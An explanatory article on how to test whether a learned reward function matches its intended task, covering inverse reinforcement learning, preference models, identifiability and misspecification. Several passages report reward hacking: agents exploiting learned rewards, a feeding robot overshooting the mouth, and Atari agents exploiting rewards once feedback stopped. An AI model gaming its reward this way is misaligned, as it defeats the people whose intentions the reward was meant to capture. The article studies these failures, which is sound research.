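# Testing Whether a Learned Reward Function Matches the Intended Task

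## What does it mean for a learned reward to match the intended task?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. A reward function scores each step the agent takes, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to increase its total score. In a board game, the reward function can simply give one point for a win, but for most practical tasks nobody knows how to write one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that even pushing a peg into a hole from camera images alone usually takes a reward function learned from data. Engineers therefore fit the function to people's demonstrations of the task, their ratings, or their choices between two short clips. Developers of language models use the same method when they ask people which of two answers is better.

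A reward function can fit all of its data and still reward something other than what its designers wanted. This is hard to check, partly because what they wanted is rarely available for comparison, and partly because a "match" can mean several things.

### A robot, a hallway and three rooms

A robot stands in a hallway. Rooms B and C open directly onto it, and room A is three steps away down a corridor. The user wants the robot to go to A if it can, otherwise to B, and to C only as a last resort.

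Each place where the robot can be is a *state*. Going through a door is an *action*, and so is a step forward or back along the corridor. The robot's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, and the sequence of states and actions that results is a *trajectory*. Suppose the reward function gives 10 for the step into A, 6 for the step into B, 1 for the step into C and 0 for every other step, and that the run ends once the robot enters a room. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

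G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, walking to A has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, compared with 6 for B and 1 for C. Walking to A has the highest return, so it is the *optimal* policy. A policy's *regret* is the difference between the optimal return and its own. The regret is 2.1 for going to B and 7.1 for going to C.

The best policy depends on more than the rewards. With γ = 0.7, the walk to A is worth only 4.9, so the robot should go to B. The best policy also depends on the starting point and the *dynamics*, which are the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. Everything here except the reward function makes up the *environment*. An environment and a reward function together form a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for the subject.

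### Task, data, reward, policy

Getting from a user's intended task to a robot's behaviour takes three steps, and each can introduce errors. People provide data about the task, an algorithm fits a reward function to the data, and a second algorithm trains a policy on the reward function.

People do not produce data in the way the algorithms assume. Methods that learn from demonstrations mostly treat the demonstrator as optimal apart from some random error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite measurable differences between human data and data simulated on such assumptions, and they doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of error outside very narrow domains. For example, a person who compares a clip of the robot halfway down the corridor with a clip of it idling in the hallway may prefer the first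 because A comes next. An algorithm that treats this choice as a judgement of the corridor itself will make the corridor rewarding. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small constructed example, with proof, in which the judgements reflect the long-run value of each state instead of its reward, and the fitted reward equals that value plus a constant. The best policy for the fitted reward then averages −1 true reward per step, although another policy has a positive average.

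Accurate training data do not guarantee that a learned reward matches the intended task either. The experiments in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gave the learner the true reward for each step an expert policy had taken. In one small grid environment, the learned function closely reproduced the true rewards on those steps but was computing something else, and its outputs became wrong when the experimenters changed the environment.

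In the last step, from reward to policy, a sound reward function may yield a bad policy because the training algorithm never finds a good one, and an unsound reward function may yield a good policy in at least one training run. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) compares policies trained while the reward function was still being learned (co-trained policies) with new policies trained from scratch on the finished function (retrained policies). The co-trained policies often behaved well in cases where the retrained ones earned little reward.

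Each of the usual tests covers only part of this chain.

| Test | What it compares |
| --- | --- |
| Score the reward function on judgements kept out of training | Learned reward and human data |
| Measure a distance between two reward functions | Learned reward and a known reward that stands in for the task |
| Train a policy and compute its return | Policy and a known reward that stands in for the task |
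| Watch the trained policy | Policy and the intended task, as the observer understands it |
| Inspect which inputs change the reward | Learned reward and the intended task, as the inspector understands it |

Every row in the table compares the learned reward with the intended task only indirectly, through a stand-in for the task, a sample of judgements, or someone's inspection.

### Five senses of "match"

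The strictest demand is that two reward functions give equal values on every step. Hardly any use of a reward function needs this. For example, doubling all the rewards in the hallway doesn't change where the robot should go. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that nearly equal reward functions can still disagree about which policies are better. If a reward function distinguishes between policies, multiplying it by a tiny number and, separately, by the negative of that number gives two reward functions that are almost equal on every step but rank policies in opposite orders.

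One way to define a match is that the learned reward and the intended reward order policies the same way, so that a policy with a higher expected return than another under one also has a higher expected return under the other. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves which changes to a reward function preserve this ordering within a given environment. These are multiplying the reward by a positive number, moving reward between steps in a pattern called potential shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged, and shifting reward among the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. For a language model that receives a prompt and gives one response, a theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows that two rewards order all policies the same way only if they differ by a positive factor and a constant for each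 prompt. The constant does not affect the ordering because the model does not choose its prompts.

A learned reward can match the intended task in one environment but not in another. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of those three moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1. If both functions reverse these signs for moves to the left and give 0 for moves straight up or down, they agree about every policy on the slippery floor. But if the floor is dry and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left. Skalse and Abate show that, in the worst case, even an arbitrarily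 small change in the dynamics can break a match. This result requires rewards that vary with where the agent lands, so it does not hold for rewards that depend only on the state and the action.

"The same ordering" is the second-strictest standard only if it holds in every environment. If it holds only in the training environment, it guarantees the same best policies there but not elsewhere.

A somewhat looser requirement is that the learned and intended rewards have the same best policies in every environment, even if they rank other policies differently. Gleave and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a positive factor and potential shaping. This guarantees the same best policies for every starting point and all dynamics, provided the states, actions and discount factor stay fixed.

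An even looser standard requires only that the learned reward and the ground truth have the same best policy in the training environment. The three-room example is from Gleave and colleagues, with numbers that continue the hallway example. The user prefers A to B to C, but the learned function swaps B and C, giving 10 for A, 6 for C and 1 for B. While A is open, the robot goes there and has zero regret, so watching it would never reveal the error. If somebody locks A, the robot follows the learned reward to C and gets a ground-truth return of 1, when it could have gotten 6 by going to B.

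The agent can end up in C even when Room A is unlocked. Room A is three steps away, and if training never finds it, the agent will learn to go to the best room it did find, which is C under the learned reward. The regret is then 7.1, even though the environment hasn't changed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give this as a reason to care about the whole ordering, since practical training algorithms often miss the optimum and the lower places in the ranking then determine what the agent does.

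The loosest sense requires only that one training run produce an acceptable policy. "Acceptable" can have a precise meaning. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, guarantees that under certain assumptions the best policy for a repaired reward does at least as well, by the ground truth, as a given reference policy. More often it means that someone trained an agent and was satisfied with the result. This sense does not quite belong on the same scale as the others, since a reward function that matches the task perfectly can still yield an unacceptable policy if training goes badly. McKinney and colleagues accept that one good policy may be all a user needs, in which case the user can discard the reward function. But they object to calling this reward learning, because they see it as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward function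 as a useful aid.

How closely a learned reward must match the intended task depends on its use. Skalse and colleagues argue formally that if a reward function is used to compute some result, any function that yields the same result as the true one will do. The function with B and C swapped is therefore good enough for a robot that will only ever work in this hallway, with A always open and a training algorithm that reliably finds it, but not for a new building or for anyone who wants to know what the user cares about.

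### The ground-truth reward as a stand-in

Regret and policy orderings both require a second reward function for comparison, but the intended task is not given as a reward function. Most experiments therefore start from an environment whose reward function the researchers know. They hide this function from the learner, generate data from it, and use it at the end as the *ground-truth reward*. McKinney and colleagues used this method with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A simulated judge compared pairs of short trajectory segments and tended to choose the one with the larger total reward, erring more often when the totals were close. With no human judges to pay, the experimenters could train fifty new policies for each setting they studied, and they could score every policy exactly using the ground-truth reward.

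This convenient setup rests on some large assumptions. The simulated judge errs in just the way the learning algorithm expects, which removes the first gap in the chain, the one between the task and the data. The ground-truth reward is also a formula that somebody wrote. In the *STARC* experiments with Reacher, a simulated arm, it combined the distance to a target with a penalty for large movements. The experiments do not test whether that formula captures what anyone wants from an arm. They use tasks that people can write down, although people turn to reward learning for tasks that they cannot. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The HalfCheetah reward is close to a weighted sum of the robot's measurements and actions, and they leave open whether the failures that other researchers have seen in harder tasks have the same cause.

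Failures in these experiments should therefore count for more than successes. A method that cannot recover a simple function from a judge that behaves ideally is unlikely to do better with people, but a method that succeeds may still fail in that harder case.

Even with a ground-truth reward, researchers have to choose which sense of "match" to measure. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) measures how closely the learned and ground-truth rewards agree when ranking a set of trajectories. Training policies took too many resources in the environments it covers, and a trained policy would show only which trajectories rank highest. The ranking score is reliable only if the set of trajectories is large and varied.

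Outside benchmarks, there is usually no reference reward function to stand in for the intended task. Gleave and colleagues suggest training one on a very large body of human data and measuring other reward functions against it. They also suggest comparing reward functions that come from different methods or data, and putting more trust in a large group that agrees. The second approach is weaker because methods that share a mistaken assumption about people could all produce the same wrong reward function.

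### Which moments mattered

Some reward models learn both a reward and an *importance weight* for each step. The weight is a number for how much that step counts towards the judgement of the whole segment. Even if the reward function is correct, the steps with the highest weights are not necessarily the ones that decided the result.

In the hallway example, the original reward function gives the walk to A rewards of 0, 0 and 10. Potential shaping can change these to 8.1, 0 and 0, with deductions for turning back that cancel the early reward. The walk's discounted return is 8.1 under both functions, and every other policy also keeps its return. Although the shaped function moves all the reward from the arrival to the first step out of the hallway, the two functions match in every sense except the strictest.

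Requiring the learned reward to equal the original on every step would not help either. The original function is the ground truth here, and it gives the reward of 10 on the step through A's door. But the choice that led the robot to A rather than B or C came at the start of the walk, well before the reward. A person comparing two clips may form their judgement at a third point, the last frame, when they see which room the robot is in.

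## How are rewards learned from people, and what does the data leave undetermined?

In every method for learning a reward from people, the engineer assumes a rule for how a person with a given reward function would act, choose or rate, and then searches for a reward function under which that rule would have produced the data. Several reward functions may fit the data equally well, or the rule may be wrong about people. More data of the same kind solves neither problem, but one does much more harm than the other.

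### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Ng and Russell, whose 2000 paper first set out the problem formally, assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Suppose that someone steers the hallway robot to room A every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, and rewards a, b and c for entering the three rooms, optimality requires only that 0.81a is at least b, c and 0, where 0 is the return for never entering a room. The rewards 10, 6 and 1 satisfy this, as do 10, 1 and 6. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell were aware of this ambiguity and, as Skalse and Abate note, worked out in the same paper how much such demonstrations leave undetermined when the reward depends only on the state.

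Later methods assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes, which provide extra information about the reward. The *advantage* of an action is the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the return from acting optimally throughout. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. In the hallway, heading for B has an advantage of −2.1 and heading for C has one of −7.1. A *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1 and only the three rooms to choose from, this demonstrator heads for A 89% of the time, for B 11% and for C less than 0.1%. An observer can infer from these frequencies that B is better than C, which flawless demonstrations would not show.

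Ramachandran and Amir combined this rule with Bayesian statistics in 2007. Their method starts with a prior probability for each reward function, updates it on the demonstrations, and returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. The spread of this distribution shows how much the demonstrations leave undetermined.

Maximum-entropy methods, which date back to work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, assume that people act as randomly as their goals allow. In the version that Skalse and Abate analyse, the demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards plus a bonus at each step, equal to a constant α times the entropy (randomness) of its choice. The demonstrator therefore varies its choices unless the reward strongly favours some over others. Gleave and colleagues report that this approach has scaled to high-dimensional environments.

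Adversarial versions of inverse reinforcement learning avoid solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. They train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the current policy's, train the policy for a while with the classifier's score as its reward, and repeat. If training succeeds, the policy behaves like the demonstrator. An ordinary classifier then gives all steps much the same score, so it is useless as a reward function. Fu and colleagues therefore gave their classifier a separate reward term, which stays informative when training ends.

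### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

Somebody who couldn't steer the robot may still be able to say which of two clips looks better. Christiano and colleagues made learning from such comparisons popular in 2017, and almost everyone since has used the same recipe, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, set out before criticising it. Let G₁ and G₂ be the sums of the learned rewards over two segments. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 is then

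P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(G₂ − G₁))

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after the two statisticians who proposed it for paired comparisons in 1952. Suppose a half-trained reward model assigns a reward of 2 for entering B and 1 for entering C, and a person compares a clip of each. The predicted probability that the person prefers B is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

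Training then minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose B and 1.31 if they chose C, and a "no preference" answer counts as half of each. If people choose B nine times out of ten, the loss is lowest when the rewards for B and C differ by ln 9, about 2.2. If everyone always chooses B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so there is no best gap. How often people disagree or make mistakes therefore determines the size of the learned reward gap.

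A ranking can be split into pairwise comparisons, so four demonstrations ranked by quality give six pairs. The T-REX method learns from ranked demonstrations in this way. None of the demonstrations needs to be good, because a ranking of mediocre attempts also shows what makes one attempt better than another.

When people give numerical ratings, the engineer can fit the reward model by ordinary regression, minimising the squared difference between each rating and the model's total reward for the segment. Cabi and colleagues got more detail by having people sketch the cumulative reward over a whole episode. Ratings can show that two clips are both terrible, which a comparison cannot, but they work only if people use the scale consistently.

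For language models, each comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which a neural network turns a prompt and a response into one number, and training maximises the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred responses. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known systems of this kind treat the whole response as a segment with a single step. Such comparisons don't show how to discount later rewards or which part of a response led people to prefer it.

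### Differences that do no harm

Even if the rule is correct and the data are unlimited, some differences between reward functions may go undetected, but many of them don't matter.

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known case in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s), the *potential*, for each state s. For a step from s to s′ by action a, potential shaping gives the new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

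Along a trajectory, nearly all the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts Φ(s₁), discounted to γΦ(s₁). After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount. Gleave and colleagues also cite a converse from the 1999 paper, that any other added term will produce entirely different best policies for some reward function and some dynamics.

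Suppose an environment has two states, 0 and 1, the agent can stay or switch at each step, and the discount factor is 0.5. Reward A gives 1 for every step that ends in state 1, including steps that stay there. Reward B is reward A plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0 for state 0 and 2 for state 1.

| Step | Reward A | Shaping term | Reward B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
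| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −2 |
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |

The returns of three simple policies come out as follows.

| Policy | A, from state 0 | B, from state 0 | A, from state 1 | B, from state 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to state 1 and stay | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Switch at every step | 4/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | −4/3 |
| Go to state 0 and stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

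From state 0, the two rewards give equal returns. From state 1, the return is 2 lower under B, whatever the agent does. Both rewards favour going to state 1 and staying there. But B gives zero reward for staying, so anyone who read its four numbers as a list of what the designers wanted would probably conclude that the designers cared only about the move to state 1.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless. So is redistributing reward over the possible next states of an action, as in the slippery-floor example, as long as the average stays the same:

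E[R′(s, a, s′)] = E[R(s, a, s′)]

where E is the average over the next states s′ that action a can lead to.

Skalse and Abate proved that shaping, positive scaling and redistribution, alone or combined, preserve the ordering of policies in a given environment. Any other change to the reward function alters how at least one pair of policies compares.

Skalse and Abate found a case in which redistribution preserves the ordering of policies under all dynamics, even though the averages change with the dynamics. Suppose that only one action in one state gives a nonzero reward, which is 1 if the agent stays put and 0.5 if it lands elsewhere. Swapping the two numbers leaves the ordering unchanged. The action has a positive average reward under any dynamics, both before and after the swap, and no other action gives any reward, so the ordering depends only on how often and how early each policy takes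 that action.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of the reward function each kind of data would determine if the data were unlimited and people followed the assumed rule exactly. No data can determine the reward for steps that never occur, and the table leaves out this ambiguity.

| Data | What stays open |
| --- | --- |
| The full policy of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
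| The full policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator, with known β or α | Shaping and redistribution |
| The exact return of each whole trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the start |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Comparisons of segments of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Nothing |
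| Comparisons of segments of any length, without errors | Positive scaling, and in some environments much more |

A judge who makes errors can reveal more about the reward function than one who never does. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble that gives either a positive reward w or −10, with equal probability. A judge who always prefers the clip with more reward will rank the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss, whatever w is. The preferences are therefore the same for w = 9 and w = 11, although the gamble is worth taking only in the second case. A Bradley-Terry judge would sometimes choose the wrong clip, and one could infer w from how often this happened. As Skalse and colleagues stress, this inference depends heavily on the precise form of the errors, and many other kinds of error would not reveal w.

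The "nothing" in the table also depends on comparing segments of different lengths, including single steps and empty segments. People usually compare clips of equal length, and adding a constant to the reward at every step then raises both totals equally and changes no comparison. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, where it is a special case of shaping, but it matters in the hallway, where the run ends when the robot enters a room. With 2 added to every step, walking to A returns 2 + 1.8 + 9.72 = 13.52, while pacing the corridor forever returns 20. Knox and colleagues saw dramatic effects from this in their own experiments, and they suspect it is partly why researchers so often force their tasks to have a fixed length.

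Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together narrow down the reward function more than either does alone if each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. But most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so collecting data from several environments may help more than adding another kind of data from the same one.

A richer reward model can also create new ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response to a prompt a mean reward and a standard deviation. Comparisons cannot determine these numbers, because adding a constant to all the means, or doubling all the means and standard deviations, leaves every choice probability the same. The paper therefore adds two absolute judgements, each giving the probability that a response's reward exceeds a fixed threshold. If the reward exceeds 0 with a probability of 84%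 and 1 with a probability of 50%, its mean and standard deviation are both 1 under a normal distribution. The ambiguity does not change how policies rank by mean reward, but the added judgements matter to someone who wants to read the rewards on an absolute scale.

### When the rule is wrong about people

All of these results rely on the assumed rule. Knox and colleagues doubt that people compare clips by their summed reward. Suppose that every step in a task gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A two-step clip of the agent walking towards the goal and another of it walking away both total −2. The standard model therefore predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, although most viewers would surely prefer the one in which the agent approaches the goal.

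Their alternative is to score each segment by its own regret, meaning the return that the agent gave up during the segment by not acting optimally. Without randomness or discounting, this is

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

where V\*(s) is the optimal return from state s. The walk towards the goal has no regret. The walk away uses up two steps and leaves the agent two steps further off, so its regret is 4. If people choose by regret with the same logistic errors, they prefer the walk towards the goal with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%.

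To test whether people's preferences follow regret or summed reward, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game in which a van has to reach its destination on a ten-by-ten grid without hitting a sheep. The workers learned the rewards as dollar amounts and then compared pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the standard summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for pure guessing. These losses mean that the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. Regret describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices very well.

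The regret model also produced better policies from these preferences, mostly when data were scarce. It led to a near-optimal policy more often with roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, while both models always did with 180 or more. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the standard model's results, and without that batch its policies did worse than random behaviour. The regret model also had an advantage because the workers already knew the reward function and could often tell a good move from a bad one, which people judging an unfamiliar task may not be able to do.

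If people do judge by regret, then a standard algorithm misreads them. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so an algorithm that expects sums of rewards will take the advantage of each step for its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what follows from this mistake, and the shaping formula supplies part of the answer. Without randomness, the advantage of a step is

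R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

which is the original reward after shaping, with V\* as the potential. Random transitions only add a redistribution over next states. So in the ideal case the algorithm has the wrong model of the person and still learns a reward that orders all policies correctly.

This result is partly luck, because when clips are of equal length, the algorithm learns the advantage plus an unknown constant. If the task can end, a large enough constant will make the agent delay ending it. The result also fails when people judge by the long-run value of states rather than by advantages, as in the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

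### How much error is too much?

When a reward function is learned from demonstrations, how far the demonstrator can deviate from the algorithm's assumptions depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate show that if only the best policies matter, an algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still works for any demonstrator who takes every action at least sometimes and the best actions most often. If the whole ordering of policies matters, the algorithm tolerates only a wrong value of β. An algorithm that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates no deviation, even when only the best policies matter.

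None of these guarantees holds if the discount factor is wrong. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ordering. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be far from the true one, even when measured by a distance that ignores all harmless differences.

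The two-state environment shows how this can happen. If the potential of state 1 is raised from 2 to 10, the rewards for the four steps become 0, 6, −10 and −4. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent should still go to state 1 and stay there. With 0.9, staying in state 0 returns 0, while going to state 1 and staying there returns 6 − 36 = −30. A demonstrator with reward A and a discount factor of 0.9 goes to state 1 and stays. An algorithm that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.5 could settle on the changed reward function, since it explains this behaviour perfectly. A policy trained on that function with the demonstrator's real discount factor would then do the opposite of what the demonstrator did. The same thing could happen if the real discount factor were 0.51, but the potential would have to exceed 100.

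Skalse and Abate prove the same result for small errors in the assumed dynamics and a similar one for small errors in the observed behaviour. For example, if a demonstrator with almost no preference between two actions chooses one of them 50.1% of the time, measuring that rate 0.2 percentage points too low reverses their apparent preference.

These are worst cases, and it is hard to say how often similar ones occur. An algorithm could choose a potential of 100, but nothing in the data favors that value. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of the results, provided the set includes the true one. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues that look less bleak. Wrong models of the demonstrator caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors.

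Researchers can improve their models of people by borrowing from psychology. Evans and colleagues adapted inverse reinforcement learning to people who discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to immediate rewards, and Singh and colleagues adapted it to people who are sensitive to risk. Another idea is to learn the reward and the model of the person together, but behaviour alone cannot distinguish someone who pursues a goal flawlessly from someone who has the opposite goal and gets every decision wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring the simplest combination of reward and model does not solve this problem, because some of the simple combinations are absurd.

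### Preferences that no reward function fits

Reward models for language models usually pool the choices of many people, and pooled choices may not correspond to any reward function, even when each person's choices are consistent. For example, suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Then two thirds prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1.

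*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses a cycle with these proportions to show that a bigger network or a larger dataset can't remove some of a reward model's error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference in the cycle requires a reward gap of ln 2, about 0.69. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any closed loop must add up to zero. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives every response the same reward and predicts 50% each time. Its loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for predictions that match the true proportions.

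*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that any departure from the Bradley-Terry model, however small, causes a sudden jump in the number of comparisons needed. For n responses, the number would rise from roughly n log n to roughly n²/δ², where δ is the largest gap between the true choice probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. This seems too strong as a claim about practice. Because n²/δ² grows without limit as δ shrinks, it looks more like the number of comparisons needed to measure the departure precisely than the harm done by ignoring a small one.

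A better reason for concern is that a misfit can reverse a conclusion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, two of one kind and two of another, and choice probabilities that fit no Bradley-Terry model. Across pairs that mix the two kinds, the average log-odds favour the first kind, but the best-fitting reward function gives that kind the lower average reward. Most of the discrepancy comes from one pair, in which people prefer the response of the first kind 98% of the time. Such a lopsided result affects the average log-odds much more than the share of comparisons won, and the first kind wins only about 48% of the mixed comparisons. It is debatable whether the average log-odds or the difference in average reward better reflects what people want. But the two would be equal if preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer who has several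 people's judgements on each pair can compare them to check the model.

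## What does training a policy on the learned reward reveal, and what does it miss?

The most direct way to test a learned reward function is to train a policy on it, then compute the policy's return under a ground-truth reward or, if there is none, ask people to watch what the policy does. For language models, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard for evaluating a reward model as a full run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) followed by tests of the finished model, but calls this prohibitively expensive.

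The trained policy depends on the training algorithm and the environment as well as the reward function, so its performance can be misleading. Training can produce a bad policy from a sound reward function (a *false alarm*), as when the hallway robot never finds room A, or a good policy from a wrong one (a *false pass*), as when the function that swaps B and C still sends the robot to A.

### Reward fault or optimiser fault?

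Andrew Ng uses a helicopter example to teach this problem at Stanford. An engineer chooses a cost function, the squared distance between the helicopter's actual and desired positions, and runs a reinforcement learning algorithm in a simulator to minimise it. The resulting controller flies much worse than a human pilot. The engineer could then improve the simulator, change the cost function or change the algorithm.

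If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly outside it, the simulator needs to be improved. If it also flies badly in the simulator, the engineer can compare the total reward for its flight with the total for a human pilot's flight. If the pilot's total is higher, a better solution existed and the algorithm failed to find it. If not, the algorithm did at least as well as the pilot according to the reward function, so the reward function must be wrong.

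The same comparison works for a learned reward. Suppose the hallway robot goes to B after training, and we use the learned reward to score the walk to A. If the learned reward is 10 for A and 6 for B, the walk to A returns 8.1 and going to B returns 6, so the algorithm failed to find the better policy. If the learned reward for A is only 5, the walk to A returns 4.05, so going to B is the better choice under the learned reward.

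A low score for the good trajectory is strong evidence that the reward function is wrong, but a high score doesn't show that it is right. Suppose the function gives 10 for A and 50 for reaching a broom cupboard at the far end of the corridor, where the robot never went in training. Comparing A with B correctly shows that the algorithm failed to maximize the reward, but a better algorithm would send the robot to the cupboard.

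The two trajectories also need to start in the same state. In the two-state environment from the previous section, reward B is a harmless reshaping of reward A. Under reward B, the best policy returns 0 from state 1, while switching at every step returns 4/3 from state 0. Comparing these two returns would wrongly suggest that reward B is flawed.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared policies trained on learned rewards with policies trained on the ground-truth reward in simulated robot tasks. The learned rewards predicted held-out preferences well, but the policies trained on them earned far less ground-truth return. The learned rewards consistently scored these policies higher than the ones trained on the ground truth, so the optimisation had worked. In a task where a robot feeds a person, the learned reward rewarded a small signed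 difference between spoon and mouth instead of a small absolute difference. If the difference turns negative once the spoon passes the mouth, overshooting by ten centimetres scores better than stopping at the lips.

### Training a new policy on the finished reward

Most papers on learning from preferences report the return of the policy trained alongside the reward model. The policy collects clips, a judge compares some of them, the reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward before collecting more clips. A good result shows that the sequence of changing reward functions led to a good policy, but not that the last function could do so by itself.

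*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found persistent *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits unintended sources of reward, only when the researchers froze the preference feedback. As long as people kept comparing new clips, they could correct an exploit after the agent had found it. The co-trained policy therefore behaved well partly because people were still giving feedback.

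McKinney and colleagues studied what happens when new policies are trained on a learned reward. In their HalfCheetah experiments, a simulated judge made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the policy trained between rounds, with totals from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten reward functions, froze them, and trained five new policies on each with the same algorithm. Longer training raised the ground-truth return of the policies trained alongside the reward functions but lowered that of the retrained policies. Choosing settings by the co-trained policies' returns alone would therefore have selected the worst reward functions for retraining.

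McKinney and colleagues think the cause lies in the clips used to train the reward model. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, most clips have high ground-truth returns, because the policy was already running well when it collected them. An example dataset from a 1-million-step run covers low to high returns much more evenly. They suggest that training on mostly high-return clips makes the reward model overfit to good running, so it gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts by moving at random.

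This hypothesis is plausible, but the ground-truth returns are consistent with two versions of it. The frozen function might score some bad gait above a good one, or it might score the good gait highest but give an untrained policy no way to find it. Comparing the frozen function's scores for the co-trained policy and a retrained one would distinguish these cases, as with the helicopter.

A second experiment, on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, gives clearer evidence. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. With a single reward network, some retrained policies did much better than their co-trained counterparts, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an *ensemble*, the average output of five networks trained on different resamplings of the data, every retrained policy did at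 least as well as its co-trained counterpart. The ensemble made almost no difference to the co-trained policies.

The co-trained policy spends most of its time inside, so the judge rarely sees clips from the outside half and the data hardly constrain the reward there. A neural network still assigns rewards to those cells, occasionally very high ones. If one of them exceeds every reward inside, the policy that maximizes the learned reward will go outside to collect it.

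A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose a network's outputs for 200 outside cells are independent, normally distributed noise around 0, with a standard deviation of 5, and the highest real reward is 10. The largest of the 200 outputs will be about 14 on average, enough to lead the agent outside. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, which reduces the largest value to about 6. Real networks make correlated errors, especially when they share an architecture and most of their data, so an ensemble usually helps less than this.

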